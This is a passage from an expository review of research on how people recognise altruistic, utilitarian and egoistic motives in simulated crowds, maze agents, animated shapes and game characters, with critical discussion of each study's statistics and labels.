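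| Encoded motive | "Egoistic" | "Altruistic" | "Utilitarian" | "Unmotivated" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | 48 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 61.5% |
| Altruism | 2 | 44 | 28 | 4 | 56.4% |
| Utilitarianism | 4 | 24 | 45 | 5 | 57.7% |
| None (control) | 20 | 0 | 10 | 48 | 61.5% |

Viewers gave 185 correct answers out of 312, or 59%, with a chance level of 25%. To compare this with the first experiment, we have to allow for the extra label. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), a study of how people read facial expressions, uses a standard correction for guessing:

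corrected score = (share correct − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

The result is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. It was 0.46 in the second experiment, compared with 0.47 without emotion and 0.49 with emotion in the first. Viewers were therefore about equally good at the task in both experiments.

Viewers mostly confused egoists with control agents, and altruists with utilitarians. They chose "egoistic" or "unmotivated" for 142 of the 156 videos of egoists and control agents, and "altruistic" or "utilitarian" for 141 of the 156 videos of altruists and utilitarians, so they picked the right pair 91% of the time. When they picked the right pair, they chose the right label within it 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They could easily tell whether a crowd was helpful, but had much more trouble telling why it was or wasn't.

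The egoists and the control crowd look similar because Headleand's control agents already head for the exits and flee the danger, and the egoism module strengthens both drives. A viewer sees the same kind of behaviour in both videos, with more urgency in the egoists' video.

The wording of the labels added to the confusion. One viewer wrote that the agent "just looks out for itself, which isn't ethical". To anyone who thinks this way, an egoist agent is also one not motivated by ethical concerns, so both labels are correct. Headleand concluded that some viewers refused to accept egoism as an ethical position. If so, an unknown number of the 26 people who called the egoists unmotivated did understand what the agents were after, but their disagreement about the word "ethical" was counted as a failure to recognise the motive.

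Altruists and utilitarians are also similar by design, since both modules favour helping and weaken the drive to reach an exit. The definitions did not separate them well either, because the definition of utilitarianism mentioned only the good of the community, not the agent's own welfare. He points out that a viewer who thinks rescuing one person serves the community could call the rescue utilitarian. Twenty-eight people labelled the altruists utilitarian, and 24 labelled the utilitarians altruistic.

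### Believable egoists and unbelievable altruists

The believability ratings put the crowds in a different order from the recognition scores. The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

| Crowd | First experiment, emotion off | First experiment, emotion on | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 3.24 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Utilitarian | 2.90 | 3.45 | 3.62 |
| Altruist | 2.67 | 3.08 | 3.09 |
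| Control | not shown | not shown | 1.87 |

These averages use the totals printed in the thesis because two of its tables contain errors. For the moral crowds in the second experiment, the column for ratings of 5 repeats the column for ratings of 4, which would mean more than 78 people had voted. The totals imply that 19 people gave the egoists a 5 and 4 people gave a 5 to each of the other two crowds. In the first experiment, the row for egoists without emotion adds up to only 50 people, and its total implies two ratings of 5, but the table shows one.

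Emotion made every crowd more believable, raising the ratings by about 17% overall. One viewer found the agents without emotion "too purposeful", while another said the emotional ones "take time to make a decision". The evidence is weaker for the altruists than for the other crowds. 19 people rated the emotional altruists higher than the unemotional ones, 23 rated them equally and 9 rated them lower. Emotion also made the altruists, if anything, harder to recognise.

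In the second experiment, viewers correctly identified the control crowd as many times as the egoist crowd, but rated it by far the least believable. Headleand takes this gap in believability as a sign that the egoism model worked and that the confusion was mainly about words. The ratings show that viewers noticed a difference between videos they often gave the same label. But they don't show whether moral modules or emotion made the moral crowds more believable, because the control crowd lacked both. A crowd with emotion but no moral modules would have separated their effects.

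Viewers found the altruists the least believable of the three moral crowds, even though most had recognised them. One complained that "they didn't protect themselves". This viewer objected to the motive itself and could not imagine people having it in an emergency. Research on real disasters suggests that such doubts are partly mistaken. According to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (2019), reviews of the evidence find that panic is rare and that survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly help each other, though not always. But the simulated altruists went further than ordinary helpers, because others' suffering could suppress their drive to flee. In the news footage, Headleand rarely saw people move closer to danger to help somebody.

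Viewers can find an inaccurate simulation more believable than real behaviour. Webster and Amos (2019), in *A Turing Test for Crowds*, showed 384 students six pairs of videos of moving dots and asked them to pick the real crowd in each pair. One video showed the recorded movements of real people crossing a university building, and the other showed a simulation of them. The students averaged 1.6 correct answers out of 6, when guessing would give 3, and 36% of them chose the simulation every time. Many could clearly tell the two kinds of crowd apart but mistook the simulation for the real one. Some wrote that real people move smoothly and know where they are going, which was true of the simulation, whereas the real people changed speed, stood around and came close to each other.

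In the 2020 version of *A Turing test for crowds*, Webster and Amos also showed the videos one at a time to 156 other students, who did no better than guessing. These results suggest that a believability rating mostly measures how well a crowd fits the viewer's expectations. Those expectations may depend on the scene. Purposeful movement looked human in a quiet lobby, but one of Headleand's viewers thought it looked artificial near an explosion.

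### How much the scores prove

Headleand concludes that viewers can identify the motives "beyond chance accuracy", but the statistics he reports do not test this directly. He used the Friedman test, which checks whether viewers consistently ranked some labels above others, regardless of which label is correct. If everyone had ranked the same wrong motive first, the result would have been highly significant. Agreement on which label fits worst can also produce a significant result. For the egoists in the second experiment, 69 of the 78 viewers ranked altruism last, which would contribute heavily to a significant result even if they had been unsure how to rank the other labels. *An android can show the facial expressions of complex emotions* (2025) raises a similar concern about ratings of a robot's face, where a target emotion can stand out just because the other emotions fit so badly.

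His conclusion is still correct, because the first choices can be compared with guessing. The lowest score in the first experiment was 28 correct out of 51, for utilitarians without emotion. The chance of doing that well by guessing is less than two in a thousand. In the second experiment, the lowest score was 44 out of 78, and the chance of doing that well by guessing is less than one in a million.

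Supplying the labels probably raised the scores. A short list suggests answers and also lets people rule out implausible ones, as *The Meso-Expression Test (MET)* (2023) explains for emotion recognition. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, agreed less when they described facial expressions in their own words than when they chose from options. In Headleand's experiments, a viewer who saw a rescue could immediately dismiss "egoistic" and "unmotivated". The second experiment had four videos and four labels, so a viewer could also work by elimination. None of the comments quoted from the first experiment uses the word "utilitarian".

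A more basic problem is that the definitions cover what actions achieve and for whom, but not why an agent performs them. A viewer could sort every video correctly by checking who benefited, without attributing a motive to anyone. The task therefore tests for altruism in the behavioural sense described earlier. The comments are better evidence of perceived motives, since viewers wrote about agents changing their minds and looking out for themselves, but only a small minority left any.

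The participants were volunteers, mostly in the UK, who came across an online survey. Headleand accepts that they may not represent any wider audience. People who choose to complete a survey about ethics may also find the definitions easier to apply than most people would.

A more serious limitation is that each crowd had only three recordings. Each viewer saw one of them in the identification test, and the thesis combines the results for all three. Injuries happened at random, with a 1 in 2,000 chance in each frame. At about 60 frames per second, that means roughly one injury every half minute if the chance applied to the whole crowd, so one recording might have shown several rescues and another none. Viewers who saw an altruist crowd without a rescue could have recognised its motive only from agents keeping their distance and stepping aside at the door.

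## Helping and hindering agents in a maze

Headleand's viewers had to infer a crowd's motives from its behaviour. Cognitive scientists have a mathematical account of how people might do this, called inverse planning. It holds that observers imagine how an agent would act under each possible goal, then favour the goals that make its actual behaviour likely. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the account from simple goals, such as reaching an object, to helping and hindering.

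### The helper's objective

Two agents, Small and Large, move around a maze that contains a flower and a tree. Small is trying to reach one of them. Large may also be after the flower or the tree, or it may have a social goal, in which case its reward depends on Small's:

Large's reward = ρ × (Small's expected reward) − (cost of Large's action)

Large helps if ρ is positive, because it gains when Small does well, and hinders if ρ is negative, because it gains when Small does badly. Moving lowers an agent's reward by 1, and staying put lowers it by 0.1. Suppose one push would raise Small's expected reward by 0.5. Pushing lowers Large's reward by 0.9 more than staying put would, so it is worthwhile only if ρ is above 1.8.

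When ρ is 1, Large weighs Small's reward and its own costs equally, which makes it a utilitarian in a two-agent world. As ρ rises, Large gives its own costs less weight and comes closer to being a strict altruist. Ullman and colleagues let ρ range from 1 to 9 but gave viewers a single label, helping, for the whole range. Their experiment therefore can't show whether viewers distinguish utilitarian from altruistic motives, which Headleand's viewers often confused.

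### Working back from actions to goals

If observers expected perfect rationality, one clumsy step would rule out the correct goal. The model therefore assumes that agents plan approximately rationally:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × value of the action under that goal)

The value is the total reward the agent can expect from then on, and β sets how reliably it picks the better action. Ullman and colleagues set β to 2, so an agent choosing between two actions whose values differ by 1 would pick the better one about 88% of the time.

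Bayes' rule turns these probabilities around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the probability of the goal before anyone has moved, and the model sets this probability equal for all goals. The model also has to infer Small's goal, because pushing Small towards the flower helps Small only if Small wants the flower.

### What viewers saw and how they judged it

Ullman and colleagues designed 24 scenarios, half of them with a movable boulder. Large could push the boulder and Small, while Small could push nothing and about 40% of its moves failed. In one scenario, Large clears the boulder from Small's shortest route and then pushes Small onto the flower. In another, Large wanders over both the flower and the tree, so either could be its goal, until it blocks Small's path.

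Twenty adults watched 96 clips, which showed each scenario in full and in three shortened versions. After each clip, they chose Large's goal from four options (flower, tree, helping or hindering) and rated their confidence. The paper compares their answers with the model's probabilities, not with an encoded goal, so the experiment did not test whether observers could identify such a goal.

The rival model used ten movement cues, such as how far Large had just moved and how close it was to Small. Ullman and colleagues fitted the weights of these cues to the viewers' own answers. The table shows the correlation between each model's probabilities and the viewers' judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

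| Judgement | Planning model | Cue model |
|---|---|---|
| All four goals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The cue model did slightly better on the flower and the tree, but it often gave helping and hindering about equal probability when viewers were sure which they had seen. It also transferred badly. Its correlation with viewers' judgements was only 0.42 when it was fitted on scenarios without a boulder and tested on those with one, and 0.36 when the two sets were swapped. For the full-length videos, the planning model's most probable goal matched the viewers' in 23 of 24 scenarios.

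The cue model may have been a weak baseline. Its cues included Small's distance from each object, but not whether that distance was shrinking or whether one agent was pushing another, which are the first things one would look for to tell help from hindrance.

One scenario also counts against the planning model. Small is about to enter the room with the flower when Large comes up behind, pushes Small one step forward and leaves for the tree. Viewers took this as strong evidence of helping. Under the model it was not, because Small was nearly there and a rational helper would not have made the effort. Ullman and colleagues add that people often help others towards goals those others are unlikely to reach, which the model's helper would not do.

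### A worked example with three motives

An observer can apply the same rule to altruism, utilitarianism and egoism. Suppose the observer starts by thinking all three equally likely. The agent first stops to help an injured agent, and later passes another one while in danger itself. The likelihoods in this table are invented.

| | Altruist | Utilitarian | Egoist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
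| Likelihood of giving aid in the first scene | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Probability after the first scene | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| Likelihood of passing by in the second scene | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Probability after both scenes | 21% | 69% | 11% |

To update, the observer multiplies each probability by the likelihood below it, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 100%, apart from rounding. After the first scene, the altruist's probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.05), or 58%.

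An observer who saw only the second scene would favour the egoist, at 61%. The first scene alone points to altruism, and only the two together point to utilitarianism, because a utilitarian helps when the benefit outweighs the loss and refuses otherwise. Another pair of scenes with the same likelihoods would raise the utilitarian's share to 90%. Someone who misses this pattern may think the agent is inconsistent, which could be why a total-maximising agent in another experiment seemed incoherent.

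Real choices overlap in the same way. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 83 people watch computer-controlled characters choose between two payoffs for themselves and another player. Some characters were utilitarian and others selfish. The table also shows what a strict altruist would do, although the experiment didn't include one.

| Compared with the alternative, the option gives | Altruist | Utilitarian | Egoist |
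|---|---|---|---|
| 2 more to the chooser, 4 more to the other | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 4 more to the chooser, 2 more to the other | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2 less to the chooser, 4 more to the other | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| 4 more to the chooser, 2 less to the other | refuses | accepts | accepts |

The experiment used these four situations and their mirror images, so the utilitarian and selfish characters chose alike in six of the eight cases. An observer would need to see the situations in both of the last two rows to identify the utilitarian.

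Participants predicted each character's next choice and did not have to name its motive. Their predictions were close to those of a Bayesian model that kept updating its estimates of how much a character valued each player's payoff. This model matched participants far better than one that used only the latest choice or one that never learned. It also outperformed more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few fixed types. If people think of motives as matters of degree, an identification test with three labels may understate what they have noticed. They may judge well how much an agent would give up for others without knowing whether to call it altruistic or utilitarian.

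Bayes' rule can only divide probability among the explanations a model includes. The worked example leaves out the possibility that the agent might have aided the first victim because they were friends. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added relationships to the planning model and tested it on everyday stories in six experiments with 1,554 participants. In their model, closeness lowers the discomfort of acts such as biting into the same burrito. Two people who share one are probably close, but sharing is weaker evidence of closeness if the food truck has nothing else left. The model captured people's inferences about desires, surroundings and relationships. In the maze, viewers could not tell whether Large would help anyone or only Small, because they never saw Large meet anyone else.

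### Hidden helpers and accidental friends

Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, tested whether viewers recognise a helper that simply follows its objective. They turned the maze into a cartoon kitchen where a strong robot can push a weak cube of cheese. They made one set of videos with the robot programmed to help, hinder or ignore the cheese, and a second set by searching for the moves that would best convince a simulated viewer of each relationship. The 98 participants could answer that the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that the video was unclear. The table shows how often they gave the intended answer.

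| Intended relationship | Robot follows its own objective | Moves chosen to convince a viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 6% | 73% |
| Hindering | 29% | 62% |
| Indifference | 75% | 73% |

Observers recognised genuine helpers much less often than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. These helpers started from random positions and often had nothing useful to do. In one video, the cheese reaches its tile unaided while the robot goes to a tile of its own, which is sensible for a helper but looks like indifference.

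The search also chose the starting positions and decided which of the cheese's unreliable moves succeeded, so some of the improvement probably came from better scenes. In the more convincing videos, the program picked the robot's moves to make it look helpful, rather than deriving them from a helper's objective. This is closer to the reputation motive in the example of Pam's rescue. The same method produced a robot that seems to push the cheese towards its goal, then traps it against a wall.

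Observers also see social motives that nobody encoded. In *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, Malik and Isik (2023) used PHASE, a set of 500 animations in which two simple shapes move around, push objects and sometimes help or obstruct each other. They asked 308 people whether the shapes' relationship was friendly, neutral or adversarial. The table shows the number of videos for which each answer was the most common.

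| Encoded relationship | Seen as friendly | Seen as neutral | Seen as adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 114 | 12 | 3 |
| Neutral | 80 | 96 | 120 |
| Adversarial | 4 | 4 | 67 |

Viewers recognised most of the friendly and adversarial pairs, but saw a social relationship in 200 of the 296 neutral ones. Malik and Isik give the example of two agents that each have the goal of taking the blue ball to the green landmark. They may look like friends working together, although neither agent's goal involves the other.

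Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, labelled the PHASE videos differently, counting a shared goal as friendly and competition for the same object as adversarial. This left only 108 neutral videos. When 200 people judged 100 of the videos, they got 89% of the relationships right. In Malik and Isik's table, the most common answer matches the encoded label in only 55% of videos. The two experiments differed in other ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the labels. People are good at seeing whether two agents' goals are compatible, but that doesn't tell them whether either agent cares about the other.

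Participants in the newer experiment also chose each agent's specific goal from a list of 36, and 78% of their answers were correct, compared with less than 3% expected from guessing. People can therefore usually identify an agent's goal from a short animation when the goal is concrete, such as moving a ball to a landmark.

### Do people plan backwards or use quick cues?

A common objection to inverse planning is that it requires far too much computation for judgements people make at a glance. Malik and Isik built an alternative called SocialGNN, a neural network that receives the positions, speeds and sizes of the shapes and a record of which ones are touching. It has no representation of goals or minds. After training on human judgements, SocialGNN matched people's answers on the standard videos better than a planning model called SIMPLE did. SIMPLE did better on 100 videos with new layouts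 and goals, but needed thousands of times as much computing power.

SocialGNN poses a stronger challenge than the 2009 cue model because it uses information about contact, which the older model lacked. SocialGNN's performance fell when Malik and Isik removed the links between agents and objects.

Ying and colleagues responded with a harder task, naming specific goals. SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The correlations were below 0.6 for an extended SocialGNN, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, and for a planning model without physics. When two agents pulled the same object in different directions, SocialGNN never identified the relationship as adversarial, apparently because agents that move together around an object look like partners. SIMPLE was also less accurate than people in these contests,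 getting 59% of the goals right compared with their 76%. The test was less favourable to SocialGNN than Malik and Isik's had been, because Ying and colleagues trained it on the encoded labels rather than on people's answers.

Ying and colleagues accept that SIMPLE is too slow to describe how people make rapid judgements, and that people may often use simple shortcuts. They suggest training a fast network to reproduce the answers that slow planning gives. The network would use visual patterns, but its answers would still reflect reasoning about goals, so people's speed is by itself weak evidence against the planning account.

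A similar dispute arose over infants, whose reactions to puppets helped to inspire the maze experiment. In 2007, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants reached for a puppet that had bumped a climber up a hill and avoided one that had bumped it down. Critics replied that the infants simply liked seeing the climber bounce at the top. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared bouncing with a social cue and argued that infants' choices depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. However, 37 laboratories later repeated the basic experiment, showing some infants the climber and others an inanimate object being pushed up or down. According to *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), only 49% of the infants who saw the climber preferred the helper, which is no different from chance. Infants might still tell helping from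 hindering, since their choice of puppet only measures which one they like.

The best current evidence suggests that adults use both methods. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned people watching 50 PHASE videos and analysed data from 25 participants. SocialGNN and SIMPLE each explained activity that the other could not, both in a region that responds to visible interactions and in a region involved in thinking about other minds. The researchers had expected SocialGNN to match activity in the first region and SIMPLE to match activity in the second. An exploratory analysis found that the match with SocialGNN peaked in the early to middle part of a video, while the match with SIMPLE kept growing. This difference in timing was clear in the first region but fell just short of statistical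 significance in the second.

Quick cues could explain why Headleand's viewers easily separated helpful crowds from unhelpful ones, since viewers could see at once when an agent stopped beside an injured person. Telling an altruist from a utilitarian requires comparing losses and gains across several scenes, and none of these experiments tested whether people do that with moving agents.

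## Game characters that help at their own cost

Most of the viewers described so far chose from a list of answers. Palmer (2013), in *Measuring the Effects of Altruism on Game Agent Survivability and Player Perceptions*, had students describe a simulated shark hunt in their own words before he showed them any statements about care or protection. In one version, goldfish swam at the shark to draw it away from others. Most viewers of that version noticed that the shark ended up with a different fish from the one it first targeted, but few wrote about sacrifice.

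Palmer wanted game characters to convey emotion through their actions instead of scripted lines. He and his supervisor, Curry Guinn, later presented the viewing experiment at a conference as *Human perceptions of altruism in artificial agents* (2014).

### The goldfish that swims at the shark

Palmer's goldfish swim in a group and flee from nearby sharks. A hungry shark targets the nearest goldfish. It switches to another only if that goldfish comes within half the distance at which the shark picked its first target. For example, if the first goldfish was 100 pixels away, a second has to come within 50.

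Under the altruism rule, when a shark picks a target, the oldest available goldfish leaves the group and swims straight at the shark. Once close, the goldfish turns and tries to flee. It died in 94.3% of cases. Only one goldfish at a time distracts any given shark.

This rule doesn't refer to welfare, so it encodes altruism only in the behavioural sense. It also fits utilitarianism, because the oldest available fish dies to save one that usually has more life ahead of it. A goldfish that wanted to maximise total welfare could make the same exchange, so viewers couldn't tell the two motives apart.

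Palmer ran 100 simulations with the rule and 100 without it, in pairs with the same starting conditions. Simulations lasted 21,654 update cycles on average with the rule and 17,380 without it. With the rule, goldfish lived 11% longer and had 33% more descendants. Sharks nearly always caught something in either version, so the rule mainly changed which goldfish died, and more of the young survived to reproduce. The sharks also lived 19% longer, because a goldfish was always swimming towards them.

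Headleand's altruist vessels did badly because they kept giving up their places to one another. Under Palmer's rule, only one fish, the one with the least left to lose, makes a sacrifice in each hunt, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

### A pilot in which nobody saw the altruism

For the viewing experiment, Palmer recorded two videos of about a minute each, one with the altruism rule and one without. He cut the simulation from 200 goldfish to 20 so that viewers could follow individual fish. The viewers were students in introductory computing classes, and everyone in a class section saw the same video.

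In a pilot with 126 students, none of the ratings differed significantly between the two videos. Viewers focused on explaining other details. The video had two sharks but only one hunted at a time, so some students thought the sharks were coordinating. Palmer had drawn a line from the shark to its target, and some students thought it was a laser or a shrink ray.

He then removed one shark, enlarged the other, exaggerated the size difference between young and old goldfish, and replaced several short scenes with one long one. He also slowed the fish by about 40% and played the video at 70% of its recorded speed. The final experiment had only 52 viewers, 27 for the video without the altruism rule and 25 for the video with it, but this time the ratings differed. A smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect, so the clearer video is the most likely reason. The altruism rule was also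 active in the pilot, but viewers couldn't pick out the behaviour.

### What viewers wrote and what they agreed with

Palmer told the students that sharks hunt when hungry and that goldfish flock together and try to avoid sharks. He asked the students to describe any other behaviour and any emotional motivations they saw. They watched the video twice, wrote for three minutes, and only then received 13 statements to rate. The table shows the average ratings for five of these statements, on a scale that evidently ran from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

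| Statement about the goldfish | Without the altruism rule | With the altruism rule | Reported *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| They seemed to care about each other | 1.70 | 2.68 | 0.003 |
| They tried to protect each other | 1.85 | 2.48 | 0.040 |
| They did so even when it was dangerous for them | 1.37 | 2.52 | 0.001 |
| They were good at distracting sharks | 1.52 | 2.24 | 0.012 |
| They cared about members of their social group | 2.07 | 2.44 | 0.125 |

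A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the videos had no effect on the ratings. Recalculating from the averages and their spread shows that Palmer counted only differences in the direction he predicted. The usual test counts both directions, which would double his *p*-values. The second statement's would then be 0.08, above the customary limit of 0.05, but the third statement's would still be significant. Palmer cites the last statement as support in his conclusion, but the difference there was not significant on either test. He also assigned videos by class section, so a difference between the classes could have contributed to the differences in ratings.

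Of the 25 viewers who saw the altruism rule, 14 (56%) agreed with the third statement, that the goldfish protected each other at their own risk. But Palmer counted only four (16%) who had written about sacrifice beforehand, and he suspects that the statements themselves influenced the ratings. The other group's ratings support this, because 8 of its 27 viewers (30%) also agreed, although no goldfish in their video had been programmed to protect others. If about 30% would agree after watching any flock of goldfish, the altruistic behaviour persuaded only about another quarter of the viewers.

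What people are told before watching an animation can affect how they interpret it. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution of Intentionality* reports that people mentioned mental states more often when animations of moving shapes had titles such as "Jealous Lover". Palmer's instructions may have worked in the opposite direction, because viewers who had just heard that goldfish try to avoid sharks had a reason to see a goldfish leaving the group as a failed escape.

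The thesis prints every written answer. At least 16 of the 25 viewers noticed the event Palmer wanted them to see, writing that the shark switched targets or caught a fish other than the one it had picked. Most of them attributed this to the shark's motives, which was not the cause Palmer intended, or gave no explanation. One called the shark "an opportunist", which fairly describes its targeting rule, and another thought it was using a "fake out strategy". One attributed the goldfish's departure to self-interest, also not the intended cause, writing that goldfish want to survive, "so they either stay together or swim away".

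Even the viewers who recognised a sacrifice disagreed about who had made it. One wrote that a bigger fish "always swims out to sacrifice itself", which matches the rule. But three of the four Palmer counted thought the group had given up one of its members. In one answer the goldfish seem to be "releasing one of their own" to keep the shark away, and in another they send out a decoy to spare a baby fish. If a group sends one member to its death, that member may be a victim rather than an altruist. A viewer who thought the group had done this could still agree that goldfish protect each other despite the danger, and a researcher with only the ratings would count that as recognising altruism.

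Free description has its own weaknesses. Students had only three minutes, so one who described the shark's route may have noticed a sacrifice and left it out. Counting words is also unreliable with so little text. Palmer reports that viewers who agreed more strongly with the third statement used more family words, and infers that they saw the goldfish as a family. Among those who strongly agreed, family words made up 0.32% of the words written. All the percentages for that group are multiples of 0.16, so one word must be 0.16% and the finding rests on two words. Both could have come from one viewer, who wrote of a "father fish" and said that the group "acted as a family".

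### Seeing the cost as a cost

According to *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, people usually judge help to be more moral when it is more demanding or painful for the helper, even if the recipient gains the same. For example, they are more willing to sponsor a friend's fundraising if it involves some pain.

Everyone could see that the goldfish died, but viewers could easily miss that it had a choice. A goldfish that strays by accident also dies, so the death looks altruistic only to someone who sees that the goldfish was safe in the group, that it headed for the shark and that another fish was the target. The last part of Palmer's rule makes the altruism harder to recognise, because the goldfish turns and flees just before the shark catches it. A viewer who looks up at that moment sees an animal trying to save itself. In inverse planning, fleeing is what an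 egoist would do, so it lowers the probability of altruism just when viewers can see that the goldfish is about to die.

### Unexpected help in Space Invaders

In Palmer's videos the helper saved other fish, whereas Candon, Hsu and colleagues (2022) studied what people think when they receive the help themselves, in *Perceptions of the Helpfulness of Unexpected Agent Assistance*. Their participants played Space Invaders, in which a spaceship shoots at enemies descending from the top of the screen. The participant started on the left and a co-player on the right. Each scored points for enemies destroyed on their own half, whoever shot them, so the co-player gained no points by shooting on the left. The instructions did not mention helping.

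Each participant played two games, in varying order. In one, the co-player helped early, crossing to the participant's side after destroying only a quarter of its own enemies. It went back when half of the participant's enemies were gone and crossed over again near the end. In the other game, it helped late, after it had cleared its own side. The same program controlled the co-player in both games, but Candon and colleagues told some participants that it was a human, others that it was a computer and others that it was an AI. They recruited 360 people and kept 186. They excluded most of the others because slow internet connections had prevented the co-player from helping as intended.

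The table shows the average ratings from 1 to 7.

| Rating of the co-player | Early help | Late help |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4.23 | 4.64 |
| Intelligent | 4.54 | 5.16 |
| Annoying | 3.61 | 2.77 |
| Warm | 2.49 | 2.56 |

A co-player that helps early sacrifices more than one that helps late, because it leaves its own enemies advancing and has to come back for them. Participants rated the early helper less helpful and more annoying than the late helper, and about equally warm. If observers rewarded visible sacrifice, they should have seen the early helper as more generous. The difference in helpfulness came from participants who met the early helper first. These participants rated it 3.99 and the late helper 5.00. Candon and colleagues suggest that late help may have seemed more logical because the co-player had nothing else to do by then.

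Participants could also easily overlook the co-player's sacrifice. The enemies on the right were still there when it got back, so helping delayed its scoring but did not necessarily lose it any points. A participant busy dodging bullets may not have known that it had left its own side unfinished. At least one noticed, writing that the co-player had come to help "before he was even finished with his side", and felt it was only right to return the favour.

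*No good deed goes unpunished* proposes that generosity is most likely to backfire when observers suspect a selfish motive or think the help harms them. Either could explain the annoyance. Candon and colleagues did not ask participants why they thought the co-player had crossed over, so the results can't show whether timing changed the perceived motive. Participants' ratings of the co-player's helpfulness were unrelated to how many of their enemies it destroyed, and were most closely related to whether they liked its behaviour.

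Large, Stodolski and Vázquez (2020) studied players of an earlier version of the game in *Studying Human-Agent Interactions in Space Invaders*. Participants considered a cooperative agent more helpful than an uncooperative one and were more inclined to help it in return.

### One act, many explanations

In the game with early help, 129 of the 186 participants shot at least one of the co-player's enemies, all of them only after the co-player had come over to their side. An early helper could therefore expect some help in return, so its behaviour is compatible with the self-interested reciprocity in the example of Pam's rescue. A late helper could not be helped in return in the same game, because it had no enemies left.

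Candon and colleagues asked these 129 people whether they had helped the co-player. Only 83 said yes, while 35 said no and 11 were not sure. Among those who said yes, the most common reason was that they had finished their own side (25 people). Twelve said they were returning the favour, nine felt they were a team, and four wanted the game to end faster. Of those who said no, seven described the game as a competition and three saw the co-player as an adversary. Someone watching recordings of these games would have seen the same act each time, and would often have been wrong to assume that the player wanted to help.

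### Does it matter who the helper is?

Participants rated the co-player as warmer when they believed it was human (3.01) than when they believed it was a computer (2.30) or an AI (2.27). This belief made no significant difference to how helpful they found the co-player or how many of its enemies they shot. The warmth ratings do not show whether participants also perceived different motives.

One experiment that did measure perceived motives found that people saw a robot seller as much less self-interested than a human one. Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), in *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, had 855 people read about a used car priced at $31,500. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, and offered the car for $29,900 or for $5,000 without explaining why. Readers rated how far they agreed that the seller was motivated by self-interest,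 on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 for Tim and 2.77 for Salesbot.

The huge discount made readers suspicious of both sellers. Their agreement that the seller had a hidden agenda rose by 1.34 points for Tim and 0.56 for Salesbot. Readers also suspected the dealership's manager more, even when the robot made the offer. That suspicion is reasonable because the dealership pays for the discount and a robot loses nothing by offering it. Many readers would have taken the deal anyway, and the odds of buying at the low price were 2.25 times as high with Salesbot as with Tim.

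The size of the discount made no significant difference to how self-interested Salesbot seemed, so readers were probably judging what robots are like in general. Its low rating for self-interest does not mean that they thought it was altruistic. Lebrun and colleagues suggest that people think a robot's actions serve its designers or operators. An observer who believes this can agree that a generous robot isn't selfish and still attribute its generosity to a designer's or operator's motives.

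## Agents trained to keep, share or maximise the total

Palmer wrote the rule that sent his goldfish towards the shark. Daylamani-Zad and Angelides (2021), in *Altruism and Selfishness in Believable Game Agents*, instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding three agents for different ways of dividing a resource with a partner. One agent keeps everything, one maximises the total and one shares equally. Thirty students played a game with each agent and judged how believable it was. They found the equal sharer the most believable and the selfish agent the least, and the researchers concluded that players find altruism more believable than selfishness. But nobody asked the players to name a motive, and none of the agents was a strict altruist. The researchers mainly wanted to make convincing game characters, which is also the aim of a newer framework, *Game Agents with Empathy* (2026).

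### Dividing tokens at different prices

In the dictator game, one person receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second person, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but dictators give 20% to 30% of the money on average, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Humans expect generosity* (Brañas-Garza, Rodríguez-Lara and Sánchez, 2017).

In the ordinary dictator game, every split of ten dollars adds up to ten dollars, so the dictator's choice cannot show whether they care about the total. Andreoni and Miller (2002) solved this in *Giving According to GARP* by varying the price of giving, which is the number of points the dictator loses for each point the other person gains. They had 176 students from economics courses divide tokens that could be worth more to one person than to the other. If a token is worth 3 points when kept and 1 when given away,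 the price of giving is 3. The students knew both values, and each point was worth ten cents.

Over 98% of the students made choices consistent enough to be described by a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes. Almost half made choices that fitted one of three simple functions exactly. In the table, *s* is the number of points the chooser gets and *o* is the number the other person gets.

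| Economists' name | Utility | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | *s* | keeps everything |
| Perfect substitutes | *s* + *o* | gives everything if the price is below 1, keeps everything if it is above 1 |
| Leontief | the smaller of *s* and *o* | gives both people the same number of points |

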